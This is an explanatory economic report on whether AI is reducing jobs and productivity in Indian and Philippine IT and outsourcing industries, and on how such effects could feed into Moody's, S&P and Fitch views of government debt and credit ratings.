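AI is only one of several possible causes of weak hiring. Almost 60 percent of India's technology-services exports go to the United States, so the industry suffers when American companies spend cautiously. NITI Aayog also lists tariffs, rules requiring companies to keep data within a country, and the rising cost of the H-1B, the American visa for skilled workers.

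Visa policy can increase or reduce Indian jobs. Business Standard reports that tougher rules have led Indian firms to hire more subcontractors inside the United States, which takes work away from Indian engineers who would have travelled there. But a firm that can't send an engineer there might keep the work in India.

Demand also differs by type of client. Demand from banks, insurers and other financial companies, along with revenue from AI, helped the industry through a weak quarter in July–September 2026, according to Business Standard's *BFSI demand, AI revenue help Indian IT firms weather Q2 growth slowdown* (2026). Financial companies are also heavy users of AI, so one might expect them to be among the weakest clients if AI were the main thing holding back demand. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since banks may have had more money to spend.

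### Is each worker producing more?

Moody's also saw no clear rise in productivity, and the Indian figures support that finding more strongly. In the year to March 2026, the industry's revenue grew by 6.1 percent and its workforce by 2.3 percent, so revenue per employee rose by about 3.7 percent (1.061 ÷ 1.023 = 1.037), to roughly $53,000.

Revenue per employee rose by about as much the year before. Revenue grew by 5.9 percent that year and the industry added 133,000 people, which gives a rise of about 3.5 percent. If AI had started to transform the industry's output, revenue per employee should have grown faster in the later year. The two rises differ by 0.2 points, which is far too small to be meaningful, particularly when Nasscom revises its revenue figures by 5 percent.

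The companies' quarterly results are no clearer. TCS increased its revenue by 0.5 percent in July–September and its staff by 0.7 percent. HCLTech's revenue grew by 2.3 percent after adjusting for exchange rates. Its revenue per employee fell by about 0.6 percent when calculated from staff at the end of each quarter, but rose by about 1.6 percent when calculated from average staff during each quarter. Because the direction of the change depends on the method, a single quarter can't settle the question. Gaurav Vasu, the head of the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that headcount was still growing largely in line with revenue.

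Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of productivity when prices are falling. Suppose AI lets an engineer do 25 percent more work, and clients respond by negotiating a 20 percent discount. Revenue per engineer doesn't change (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), although the engineer is more productive. Nasscom's figures could hide a large gain of this kind. They could also overstate a gain, because they include hardware sales and inflation, and because a shift towards better-paid engineering work raises the average even without AI.

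The gains of 10 to 20 percent in pilot projects are consistent with the flat national trend. The gains may not have spread far beyond the pilots, or clients may have received the benefit through lower prices. We can't tell which from published figures, because they include no good measure of how much an Indian programmer now produces in an hour.

### Official projections

NITI Aayog's October 2025 roadmap sets out two scenarios for 2031. It counts technology workers in every industry, including banking and retail, so its starting figure is higher than Nasscom's.

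| Workforce | 2023 | 2031 if India does not adapt | 2031 if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

A foreword to the roadmap mentions up to 4 million new opportunities in technology. The gain over 2023 would be only 2 to 2.5 million. The 4 million figure appears to be the difference between the good and bad outcomes.

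Two assumptions drive the technology scenarios. IT services revenue grows by 3 to 9 percent a year, and the price clients pay per full-time worker rises by 5 to 8 percent a year, because AI makes each worker more productive and the average worker becomes more skilled. Dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in the price per worker gives the yearly change in jobs:

| Revenue growth | Price per worker rises 5% | Price per worker rises 8% |
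|---|---|---|
| 3% | −1.9% | −4.6% |
| 6.1%, as in the latest year | +1.0% | −1.8% |
| 9% | +3.8% | +0.9% |

Over eight years, the extreme combinations would either cut the number of jobs from 7.75 million to about 5.3 million or raise it to about 10.5 million. NITI Aayog's scenarios lie inside that range, though it also had to estimate the effect on technology workers in other industries.

In the latest year, employment did better than either figure in the middle row, because revenue per employee rose by only 3.7 percent. The industry has kept adding jobs partly because the productivity gains that NITI Aayog expects have not yet appeared in its revenue. If they appear and sales don't grow faster, the same model predicts few new jobs or a decline in employment.

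NITI Aayog's assumptions probably understate what AI can do now, because the pilot projects used tools from 2025 or earlier. In its roadmap, NITI Aayog already rated junior testers and first-line support agents most at risk, and expected data architects and experienced developers to keep their jobs but do them differently.

In February 2026 NITI Aayog set a target for the industry to earn $750–850 billion by 2035, up from about $265 billion in 2024. It derived the target from the government's plans for the whole economy. Reaching it would require growth of more than 10 percent a year. At the 5 to 7 percent NITI Aayog currently expects, revenue would fall $250–300 billion short. That expected rate is in the middle of the range in its jobs model, where employment could rise or fall.

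To reach the better outcomes, NITI Aayog proposes a national AI talent mission that would bring AI into schools and universities, retrain current workers and attract specialists from abroad. It says existing training schemes are scattered across ministries that don't coordinate. It also estimates that India has only half the AI specialists that employers want. Retraining could fill some of those posts, but a mid-career tester would have much to learn before designing AI systems, and the roadmap doesn't show how many could make the change.

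Forecasts for the whole Indian workforce are milder. A World Bank Group executive director said slightly over 4 percent of Indian jobs are at risk from AI, according to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects no widespread job losses because so many Indians do physical work, but it sees greater danger in IT and call centres, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Unlikely To Cause Widespread Job Losses In India*.

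### Whether "no clear illustration" is fair

Moody's description is fair for the country and for the industry as a whole. Revenue, exports and employment were growing in the latest full-year figures, and four of the five largest firms added staff in the most recent quarter. Revenue per employee was not rising much faster than before. Where hiring is weak, American demand, visa rules and the end of the pandemic boom are credible explanations alongside AI.

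The description "no current clear illustration" is fairer about productivity than about jobs. There is no strong evidence of a productivity gain in India beyond pilot projects and companies' own accounts. On jobs, the World Bank's study used a very large sample and found the slowdown where theory predicts it. I would not call that proof, but it is some evidence, and the description could leave a reader thinking there is none.

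People looking for work in the most exposed office occupations face a harder market, with listings down by about a fifth. The same is probably true for people applying to multinationals' Indian branches. It may also be true for experienced testers, maintenance programmers and support staff, though the evidence for them is mostly one recruiter's account. Reports on new graduates conflict, with some describing much lower hiring and others describing intakes of 20,000 or more at TCS and Infosys.

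## What the figures show for the Philippines

The Philippines relies more heavily on outsourcing than India does, and on a narrower range of services. Its IT-BPM industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP). Both figures are still rising, but IBPAP now expects revenue to grow much faster than employment. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, the industry employs fewer people than it does today.

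### A country of call centres

AMRO, which monitors the economies of South-East Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, puts the industry's 2024 revenue at $38 billion, or 8.2 percent of GDP. Like the 7 percent figure for India, this percentage overstates the industry's share of the economy, because it compares revenue with GDP, which counts only value added. The industry provided 3.8 percent of all jobs and about 64 percent of services exports. It brought in more foreign currency than anything except remittances, the money that Filipinos abroad send home.

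Contact centres accounted for 83 percent of that revenue and 89 percent of the jobs. In India, all business process outsourcing combined brings in only about 19 percent of the industry's revenue.

*Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study, gives 2024 figures for each part of the Philippine industry. Its categories overlap, so the rows in the table below add up to more than the industry's total.

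| Segment | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact centres and business processes | 1.6 million | $32 billion | $20,000 |
| Health care services | 190,000 | $4.2 billion | $22,000 |
| IT services and software | 180,000 | $6.1 billion | $34,000 |
| Animation and games | 20,000 | $180 million | $9,000 |

India's industry earns about $53,000 per worker, roughly two and a half times the Philippine average.

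This mix of work probably makes the Philippines more vulnerable than India, but not because AI is much better at answering calls than at writing software. The ILO's 2025 exposure scores for the two kinds of job are close, and AI has since improved so quickly at programming that developers may now be more exposed than call-centre workers.

The bigger difference is that cheaper call handling probably attracts less extra demand than cheaper software does. Bjurman Bergman and Wang add that IT firms can build and sell AI tools, while most contact-centre firms lack the staff to build them and would be competing with their own main product if they did. India also has large engineering and research businesses to fall back on, whereas in the Philippines one good voice system could affect nearly nine-tenths of the industry's jobs.

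### Jobs and revenue so far

Employment in the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025, according to The Straits Times. Manila Bulletin (2026) reported a slightly larger rise, from 1.82 million to 1.9 million. The contact-centre and business-process segment, the most exposed part of the industry, added roughly 60,000 workers and reached 1.68 million, also a rise of about 3.7 percent. Its share of the industry's jobs therefore hardly changed.

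The table below compares growth in revenue and jobs. The 2023 figures come from Ammachchi's *The Philippine Paradox* (2026), and the 2025 figures from BusinessWorld's *IT-BPM industry still bullish on growth*. The forecasts are IBPAP's from September 2026, as reported by the Chinese-language Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报 in *2027年行業收入將達450億美元 IT-BPM行業靠AI實現增效不增人* (2026). The last column is revenue growth divided by job growth.

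| Year | Revenue | Jobs | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +9.2% | +8.2% | +0.9% |
| 2025 | +5.3% | +4.0% | +1.3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | +5.0% | +2.6% | +2.3% |
| 2027 (forecast) | +6.4% | +2.6% | +3.7% |

Ammachchi points out that employment growth has slowed since generative AI arrived in late 2022. Revenue growth has slowed by nearly as much. If AI had let firms in Manila do the same work with fewer people, employment growth should have slowed much more than revenue growth. The slowdown up to 2025 looks more like weaker demand. AI could have contributed to the weaker demand if American clients used it to handle calls themselves, but these totals can't show whether they did.

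The Philippine figures show no sign of a productivity boom up to 2025 either. BusinessWorld reported that the industry had gained 450,000 jobs and $10.5 billion in revenue since IBPAP drew up its long-term plan in 2022. That implies the industry started with about 1.45 million workers and $29.5 billion in revenue, or $20,300 per worker. By 2025, revenue per worker was about $21,100, an increase of 3.5 percent, which is a fall after inflation. Moody's was right that the industry's totals show no clear gain, though, as in India, lower prices could be hiding real gains in how much each agent gets done.

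The forecasts for 2026 are more suggestive. In January, IBPAP expected $42 billion in revenue and nearly 1.97 million workers by the end of the year. In July it expected $42.3 billion and 1.96 million workers, and in September it left its revenue forecast unchanged but lowered the number of workers to 1.94 million. Over those months, the revenue forecast rose slightly while the expected number of new jobs fell from about 70,000 to 40,000. This would fit AI starting to replace hiring, but it would also fit the industry winning better-paid work. Rounding accounts for some of the change.

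Jack Madrid, then IBPAP's president, told reporters in September that revenue growing faster than headcount was strong evidence that AI had begun to raise the value of the work. But he was describing a forecast, which can't show that this has already happened. He gave the hypothetical example of 70 people doing a job that once took 100. That would raise output per worker by 43 percent, while IBPAP's figures imply a 2.3 percent rise in revenue per worker in 2026. Madrid was about to join a speech AI company, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP chief Jack Madrid leaves post to join speech AI firm Sanas* (2026).

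### The lower target for 2028

In 2022 IBPAP set a target of 2.5 million workers and $59 billion in revenue by 2028. In July 2026 IBPAP (2026) replaced it with ranges of 1.85 to 2.14 million workers and $43.3 to $50.5 billion in revenue.

To find the growth that each outcome requires, divide the 2028 figure by the 1.9 million workers of 2025 and take the cube root, since there are three years to go. For the old target:

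*(2.5 ÷ 1.9)^(1/3) = 1.096, or 9.6 percent a year*

| 2028 outcome | Workers | Job growth needed each year | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set in 2022 | 2.5 million | 9.6% | $23,600 |
| New best case | 2.14 million | 4.0% | $23,600 |
| New worst case | 1.85 million | −0.9% | $23,400 |

To meet the old target, the industry would have had to grow more than twice as fast as it did in 2025. The economist J.C. Punongbayan therefore sees the cut as partly a correction of ambitious expectations, and says it does not alone show that AI has caused a shock to employment.

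The 2.5 million target was the highest of three scenarios in 2022. It assumed 1.1 million new jobs on top of the existing 1.4 million, while the others assumed 700,000 and about 300,000, according to Manila Bulletin (2022). Two months before ChatGPT came out, IBPAP's president, Madrid, called the middle scenario the most realistic. It would bring the total to 2.1 million by 2028, almost the same as IBPAP's best case today.

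Revenue per worker is also nearly the same in all three outcomes. IBPAP describes its new strategy as a shift "from capacity to capability", with success depending less on the number of workers and more on the value each one creates. Yet its best case projects no more revenue per worker than the 2022 plan did. The new best and worst cases differ in how much work clients buy. In the worst case, revenue per worker rises by a little over 3 percent a year while sales grow by only 2.4 percent, so employment falls.

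In the new outlook's worst case, highlighted in Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026), revenue rises while the number of jobs falls slightly from its 2025 level. IBPAP's latest yearly forecasts are more optimistic, with 1.99 million workers in 2027. If employment grew at the same rate in 2028, it would reach about 2.04 million. It would have to grow by 7.5 percent that year to reach the best case.

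AI was only one of the reasons IBPAP gave for the cut. At the July briefing, Madrid also blamed slower investment decisions and tougher competition from South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Colombia, Costa Rica and Vietnam, according to Zapanta in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*. South Africa's industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in its 2025/26 financial year, its best result since 2018, according to Mzekandaba (2026) in *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*. Foreign companies evidently still want people to do this work, and some of the jobs the Philippines had hoped for may be going to South Africa.

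### What firms told the World Bank

Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed exporters, workers and officials in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. They also used IBPAP's survey of its members about AI. Two-thirds of the firms were actively using it. Eight percent reported job losses because of AI, 13 percent reported gains, and about a quarter said AI had changed which roles they needed.

These are percentages of firms, not jobs, so Concentrix, a contact-centre company with about 100,000 employees in the Philippines, could count the same as a studio with 50. If the 8 percent included a few of the largest employers, job losses could easily outweigh job gains. The survey also covers 2024–25, before the latest AI systems were released.

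The case study's most alarming evidence is a chart of online job adverts. By 2024, adverts for both IT and contact-centre work had fallen to less than half their level at the end of 2022, while adverts for shop assistants had risen. Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe this as a sharp decline in jobs, but employment in the industry grew by 8.2 percent in 2023 and kept growing in 2024.

Staff turnover could explain part of the difference. Suppose a centre with 1,000 agents loses 400 a year and wants to add 80. It has to hire 480 people. If only 160 leave the following year, it can add another 80 by hiring 240. Adverts could halve without any job losses, although people looking for work would still find fewer openings. The end of 2022 may also have been an unusually busy time for hiring. Philippine job adverts have been a poor guide to employment, so the advert data for the rest of the region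 may be unreliable too.

Managers gave the researchers more direct evidence about entry-level work. Many contact centres have three levels of agents. The first handles simple requests, the second knows a particular client's business, and the third deals with matters such as fraud. AI was already resetting passwords and updating customers' profiles, and companies planned to cut first-level jobs by up to 10 percent in 2025. Some firms expected AI to take over up to half of the simple tasks and calls within three years.

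Some medical coding firms, which turn doctors' notes into codes for insurance claims, expected to need 15 percent fewer staff in 2025 unless they won new clients. Some were also hiring and training fewer graduates. These were plans, and the contact-centre segment as a whole added 60,000 workers that year, so growth elsewhere outweighed any cuts these firms made.

Firms also reported productivity gains. Software that writes up calls saved 30 to 60 seconds on each one and made agents about 10 percent more efficient. AI training tools, which stage practice calls and pick out a recruit's weaknesses, brought new agents up to standard 20 percent sooner. These are companies' own estimates, but in line with the 15 percent gain in the customer-support experiment. Clients seem to be the main reason such gains haven't spread further. Many run old computer systems, keep poor data or don't want to pay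 for automation until they know it will save money.

Filipinos have taken to AI quickly. In March 2024, their ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly four times the world average. Employers still complain of a skills shortage. Only about 15 percent of applicants for contact-centre jobs succeed, and Bjurman Bergman and Wang expect that share to fall as simple calls disappear and the remaining work gets harder.

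They also describe how the country could lose income even if its contact centres stay busy. Foreign companies own most of the large centres and often develop their software elsewhere. Some of the health care firms, for example, have their IT departments in India. If an AI system does half the work on a contract, the payment for that half may go to the country where the system was built. A centre in Manila could then look more productive while less of the contract's revenue reached the Philippines.

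In 2026, the World Bank's World Development Report named the Philippines among the economies most exposed to generative AI and warned of mounting disruption to outsourcing, according to Manila Bulletin's *World Bank* (2026). This is a judgement about risk, so it doesn't conflict with Moody's statement about what has happened so far.

### Benched workers and new sites

Layoffs are harder to see in the Philippines than in many countries. Employers can put staff on "floating status", which suspends them from work for up to six months without formally ending their employment. According to Ammachchi, Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs because doing so can attract regulators' attention.

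Workers and unions have complained about several cases. The contact-centre company TTEC allegedly benched at least 1,500 people at several sites, and former employees said that the American telecoms company Verizon had ended its contract. About 400 Wipro employees in Cebu went on floating status late in 2025 for alleged poor performance. These two cases cover about 0.1 percent of the industry's workers, and neither explanation mentions AI. But the cases show how a loss of work could stay hidden for months, particularly if firms keep counting benched staff as employees.

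More than a dozen foreign outsourcing companies expanded in the Philippines in the year to July 2026. Concentrix announced a Quezon City site that it expects to create 4,000 jobs. In October the contact-centre company TP opened its 29th Philippine site, with more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). Companies publicise openings but not closures, so these announcements exaggerate growth. Still, a firm that expected AI to replace its agents within a year or two would be unlikely to open large new offices for them.

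Madrid said in July that AI had affected some entry-level jobs but that firms had been able to move the employees to other work. This may well be true, but reassigning employees doesn't help people who have yet to be hired. IBPAP's published totals don't separate beginners from experienced staff, so they can't show whether the Philippines has the kind of gap that the Stanford study found among young Americans, or whether AI is closing the usual way into the industry.

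Guanzon (2026), in *AI makes BPO easier, but workers fear what comes next*, reports that agents in Davao use AI to reply faster, correct their grammar and cope with heavy workloads, but fear that it will eventually replace them. Clients' plans give them some reason to worry. *Do More, Use Less*, by the research firm ISG, reports a survey in which over 60 percent of companies expected to outsource more work over the next two years, and about a third expected to need fewer people for it, counting their own employees as well as contractors' staff.

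### American moves against offshoring

Nearly three-quarters of the contact-centre segment's clients are in the United States, so American politics could hurt Philippine employment whatever happens to AI. The Straits Times names two threats: the Keep Call Centers in America bill, which has support from both parties in Congress, and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, to bring call-centre work back to the United States.

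Both were still proposals in November 2026, though even proposals can make clients hesitate. Punongbayan argues that researchers should study this effect separately from automation.

If American policy is the main problem, revenue and jobs should slow together, and work for American clients should slow more than work for European or Asian ones. If AI is the main problem, jobs should slow more than revenue, regardless of the client's country. IBPAP cut its 2026 forecast for jobs but not for revenue, which looks more like the second pattern. There are no published figures by client country to show whether work for American clients has slowed more.

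The two threats could also reinforce each other. An American company that stops using agents in Manila might not want to pay American wages for the same work, and could use AI instead. The Philippines would lose those jobs because of a political decision, even though AI ended up doing the work.

IBPAP has responded by looking for clients outside the US. In September it formed a coalition with banks, property developers and investment agencies, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IBPAP forms coalition to seek new investors beyond US market* (2026). Finding European or Asian clients would protect the industry from decisions by Congress, but AI would still be a threat.

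### Training for which jobs?

IBPAP plans to win more complex work in health care, banking and finance, and to attract more global capability centres. It offers free training with government agencies through several schemes, including an AI academy in Cebu. AMRO also recommends specialised services, which it says will require better education, faster broadband, cheaper electricity and other utilities, and looser limits on foreign ownership. The Philippine government has proposed raising public spending on education to 4 percent of GDP, from an average of 3.2 percent over the past decade.

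The sectors that could absorb displaced contact-centre workers are small. If AI removed a tenth of contact-centre jobs, about 168,000 people would need other work. Health care services and IT services together employ about 370,000 people, so they would have to grow by 45 percent to employ them all. The country's capability centres have created just over 20,000 jobs so far. The more specialised work may not be safe either, as the medical coding firms' plans show.

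Contact-centre firms also have little reason to pay for the training. A director of one Philippine conglomerate told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that competitors readily recruit agents who have improved their skills. The researchers conclude that the government will have to pay for much of the training. They also warn that some first-level agents lack the basic education that harder work requires, and that there may not be enough of that work for those who qualify.

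Public training can also prepare people for the wrong jobs. Economists and education experts said in September that AI threatens occupations in which the country has traditionally invested, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH urged to rethink workforce strategy as AI threatens clerical jobs* (2026). Punongbayan asks, "upskill into what?" He wants the government and IBPAP to identify jobs that trainees can realistically get, and to judge each scheme by how many people find work, how long they keep it and what they earn. IBPAP's July announcement names its training schemes but gives no such results.

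## What AI could mean for government debt and credit ratings

A credit rating agency writes about jobs because governments repay their debts partly with taxes on what workers earn. An agent in a Manila call centre pays income tax, and pays more tax when she spends her wages. Her employer earns dollars, which the country needs to pay for imports and repay foreign debts. If an American client replaces her with AI, the Philippine government loses the tax and the country loses the dollars. The company that supplies the AI probably pays most of its taxes in another country.

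AI can affect a government's ability to repay its debt in at least five ways. The last column of the table matches each one to a factor in Moody's published method for rating governments, based on Moody's definitions of those factors.

| Channel | How AI could help | How AI could hurt | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Workers produce more | Exporters lose contracts | Economic Strength |
| Tax revenue | Profits rise and tax offices catch more evasion | Fewer people pay tax on wages | Fiscal Strength |
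| Foreign currency | Exporters sell more services or AI hardware | Foreign clients use AI instead of buying services | Susceptibility to Event Risk |
| Support for the unemployed | New jobs reduce the need for it | Benefits and retraining cost more, and unrest may grow | Fiscal Strength and Susceptibility to Event Risk |
| Infrastructure | Networks and data centres make later growth possible | The government borrows years before the gains arrive | Fiscal Strength |

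### How Moody's rates a government

The method in Moody's' *Sovereigns* (2022) has four factors:

1. Economic Strength covers growth, the size of the economy and income per person.
2. Institutions and Governance Strength covers how well a country makes policy and enforces its laws.
3. Fiscal Strength covers the government's debt and how easily it can afford the interest.
4. Susceptibility to Event Risk covers sudden trouble in politics, in the banks, in the government's access to loans or in the supply of foreign currency.

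Moody's gives Economic Strength and Institutions and Governance Strength equal weight. It combines the result with Fiscal Strength, using weights that vary between countries, and then accounts for event risk. This produces a three-notch range, which often includes the final rating. The analyst proposes a rating to a committee, according to UNDP, the United Nations' development agency.

Moody's gives growth a weight of only 25 percent within Economic Strength. Income per person counts for 35 percent, the size of the economy for 30 percent and the stability of growth for 10 percent. Moody's also averages growth over ten years, five of which are forecasts. These rules make it hard for a modest gain in growth from AI to change a rating.

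Suppose AI raises a country's average growth over the ten years from 4.2 to 4.6 percent. Its growth score would improve by one step on a 20-step scale. After weighting, Economic Strength would improve by about a quarter of a step, and the combined score for the economy and institutions by about an eighth. In the earlier outsourcing example, AI added 0.12 percentage points to annual growth for five years, which would raise the ten-year average by only 0.06 points. But analysts can adjust the Economic Strength score by up to nine notches, so they could give AI much more influence if they expected it to transform an economy.

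A loss of exports could matter more than slightly slower growth. Moody's lists a gradual loss of competitiveness that reduces export revenue as one of the signs that a government may default. This is the most obvious danger for a country like the Philippines, where outsourcing provides well over half of services exports.

The amounts are still manageable. Losing a tenth of the Philippine industry's revenue would worsen the current account (roughly, what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there) by at most about 0.8 percent of GDP. The effect would probably be smaller, because foreign-owned call centres already send some of their profits abroad. Moody's generally regards current account deficits below 5 percent of GDP as small.

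The score for event risk depends on the worst of its four areas. A severe shortage of foreign currency could therefore hurt a rating even if the country's banks and politics were sound. But if politics is already the weakest area, a moderate loss of export income might not change the score.

Moody's treats unemployment mainly as a source of political risk. Countries at the bottom of its scale have mass unemployment, large disparities of wealth, and conflict that disrupts the work of government. Many emerging-market governments pay little or nothing to people who lose their jobs, so families bear most of the cost. In those countries, job losses may affect the credit rating more through unrest than through the budget.

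### The debt equation

Economists usually measure a government's debt as a percentage of GDP, known as the debt ratio. It changes from year to year as follows:

*next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit*

The interest rate is the average rate the government pays on its debt. The growth rate is how fast GDP grows, without adjusting for inflation. The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest payments, minus revenue, as a percentage of GDP.

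Take an invented country with debt of 80 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 7 percent, growth of 10 percent and a primary deficit of 2 percent:

*80 × 1.07 ÷ 1.10 + 2 = 79.8*

The debt ratio falls slightly even though the government is borrowing more. If GDP is $100 billion in the first year, debt rises from $80 billion to $87.8 billion, but GDP rises to $110 billion. The next table changes one number at a time.

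| Change | Debt ratio next year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.82% | – |
| Growth is half a point higher | 79.47% | −0.35 |
| Growth is half a point lower | 80.17% | +0.36 |
| The interest rate is half a point higher | 80.18% | +0.36 |
| Tax revenue falls by 0.5 percent of GDP | 80.32% | +0.50 |

A half-point change in growth moves the debt ratio by about a third of a percentage point a year. After ten years, the ratio would be 75.4 percent with the faster growth, 78.4 percent with the original growth and 81.6 percent with the slower growth.

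Losing tax revenue worth half a percent of GDP does more harm than losing half a point of growth. The two would often happen together, since a shrinking industry also pays less tax. Outsourcing workers tend to be better paid than most people in their countries and to work for registered companies, so losing one of their jobs may reduce tax revenue more than losing an average job.

Because the equation uses growth in money terms, a productivity gain helps only if it raises the country's income. If clients receive the whole gain as lower prices, as in the earlier example of the Indian engineer, the government collects no more tax and the debt ratio does not improve.

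The equation also leaves out exchange rates. Suppose a quarter of the invented country's debt is in dollars, and falling service exports weaken its currency until a dollar costs 10 percent more. That adds about 2 percentage points to the debt ratio, more than any change in the table.

### Moody's February analysis of AI and public finances

In February 2026 Moody's published a research note on how AI could affect government budgets. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that Moody's put the average productivity gain across 106 countries at 1.5 percent a year. Adding that much to the invented country's growth would bring its debt ratio down to 78.8 percent in the first year, instead of 79.8.

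This figure is optimistic for emerging markets. In the World Bank's most favourable scenario, AI adds only 0.8 percentage points to their annual potential growth, though the two institutions measure different things. An average across 106 countries also doesn't show what Moody's expects for India or the Philippines.

Moody's also said, citing IMF data, that collecting taxes with digital systems that use AI could raise revenue by up to 1.3 percent of GDP in countries that enforce their tax laws poorly. In the invented country, the full gain would lower the debt ratio by 1.3 points every year, more than the productivity gain would. A government could benefit even if local companies hardly used AI, though it would still need competent tax officials and good records.

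But the note warned governments not to treat AI as an "immediate fiscal windfall", because many of the costs come first. Budgets often set aside only a fraction of a percent of GDP for AI itself. The larger sums go to electricity grids, water systems and networks, often through state companies and investment funds:

| Country | Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| China | Expansion of state electricity grids for AI and data centres | 4% |
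| Qatar | A sovereign wealth fund's project for data centres and computing | 9% |
| South Korea | A new sovereign wealth fund's plans over five years, mostly for high technology | 5.7% |

Some of this money will never appear in official government debt, but the government may have to step in if a state company cannot repay its loans. Moody's called this exposure "indirect but potentially material".

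The debt equation shows how long such investments can take to lower the debt ratio. Suppose the invented country borrows an extra 4 percent of GDP for infrastructure, which raises its debt from 80 to 84 percent of GDP, and growth then rises by half a percentage point. The debt ratio takes about ten years to fall below the level it would have reached without the project, or about 14 if growth doesn't improve until the sixth year. A poorer government that already pays high interest may reasonably decide to wait, although it then risks missing some of the growth. Moody's described this choice as a trade-off between more fiscal risk now and a later share in AI's benefits.

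Moody's also said in the note that the loss of revenue from taxes on labour could equal or exceed the other tax gains from AI. It therefore did not predict in February whether AI would improve public finances overall. Its caution in November about India and the Philippines is consistent with that.

### Moody's forecasts for 2027

Moody's expects growth in emerging markets to slow from 4.5 percent in 2025 to about 4 percent in 2027, according to 金融界's *穆迪：全球经济增长料在2027年企稳 油价明年中开始下降* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website. Moody's also expects world growth to slow from 2.8 percent in 2025 to 2.6 percent in 2026 and then stay near that rate. The half-point slowdown in emerging markets is as large as the change in growth in the debt example, so an ordinary slowdown could hide or cancel a gain from AI of that size.

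In the November outlook, Moody's said most emerging-market governments would stabilise their debt despite higher interest rates, by limiting spending, raising more revenue or both, Daily Pioneer reported. It also warned that rigid budgets could leave them with little money to respond to another shock, such as a record El Niño. A sudden loss of outsourcing jobs would put similar pressure on a budget.

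Brazil, China and India are exceptions. Moody's expects their public debt to rise because of primary deficits and growing interest payments, with interest adding more than the deficits in China and India. The quoted forecast for China and India refers to "debt amounts", so it doesn't necessarily mean debt will rise relative to GDP. In the debt example, the amount owed rose by almost 10 percent while the ratio fell slightly. India's economy is growing fast, and Moody's had already raised its growth forecast for the 2027 financial year from 6.5 to 7 percent.

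AI appears in these forecasts mostly as investment, and none of them depends on it making Indian or Philippine workers more productive. Moody's expects spending by the largest cloud companies to stay near $1 trillion in 2027, but to grow by 25 percent instead of roughly 100 percent, which would give the world economy less of a boost. In its separate outlook for governments, Moody's says this investment helps support steady growth and stable debt, though it also warns that the returns could disappoint.

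If returns on AI investment are disappointing, an emerging market could suffer from falling exports of chips and electronics, falling share prices, or cuts to American clients' technology budgets. Disappointing returns could also mean that AI is replacing fewer workers than investors had hoped. India might then keep some outsourcing jobs that AI would have taken, but still lose orders because its clients were short of money.

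Moody's expects credit conditions to weaken in 2027, mainly because of higher financing and energy costs. Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026) quotes Moody's prediction that disruption of companies' business models "will become more visible", with some firms gaining from higher productivity and others losing their power to set prices. Moody's was writing about companies in general, but clients of Indian IT firms already want a share of the savings from AI.

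### What S&P and Fitch expect

S&P Global Ratings and Fitch Ratings are Moody's two main competitors. Like Moody's, they have written more in recent months about the financing of AI than about outsourcing jobs.

S&P warned in December that emerging-market borrowers faced higher interest rates, a stronger dollar and competition for capital, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). S&P expects global bond issuance to grow by only 2.7 percent in 2027, while the six largest cloud companies could invest more than $1.4 trillion. Moody's lower figure may cover fewer companies or different kinds of spending. If technology companies borrow heavily, lenders could charge other borrowers higher interest rates, including the governments of countries where few people use AI.

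S&P sees exports of AI hardware as an important support for growth in Asia. Free Press Journal's *Asia-Pacific Growth Set To Slow To 4.4% In 2027* (2026) lists China, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam as places where these exports have been strong. S&P forecasts 7 percent growth for India, which sells relatively little AI hardware, and attributes it to household consumption, government investment and exports of goods. These sources don't depend directly on the software industry, which may be one reason worries about Indian IT jobs haven't lowered forecasts for the whole economy.

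Fitch addressed jobs and taxes more directly. In July it said AI would probably make economies more efficient but could also displace workers and erode tax bases, "especially in developed markets", according to webindia123's *AI driving credit risk, may threaten jobs and tax revenues* (2026). Rich countries have more office workers and generally rely more on wage taxes, so that distinction makes sense as a general rule. It may be less true of the Philippines, where so many well-paid office jobs are in one industry.

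Fitch's outlook for governments in 2027 is "neutral". According to webindia123's *Fitch sets 'Neutral' global sovereign outlook for 2027* (2026), Fitch expects the median government's debt to slip from 55 to 54.8 percent of GDP. It lowered its view of North America and Western Europe to "deteriorating" because of their high debts and raised its view of Asia-Pacific to "neutral". Hürriyet Daily News' *Fitch sets neutral global sovereign outlook for 2027* adds that Fitch lists as a risk a sharp fall in AI-related share prices or investment.

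In October, Fitch also published a stress test of how AI could affect companies, covering 107 lines of business under an unfavourable five-year scenario. Ratings were most at risk in services, media and software (Alves, *Fitch*, 2026). AI would have little or no effect on ratings in 86 percent of the lines of business (Beinsure, *AI Could Trigger Rating Downgrades in High-Risk Sectors, Insurance Insulated*, 2026). Retail banks scored 40, which indicates a possible downgrade of one notch (Randall, *AI poses moderate disruption risk to wealth managers and retail banks*, 2026).

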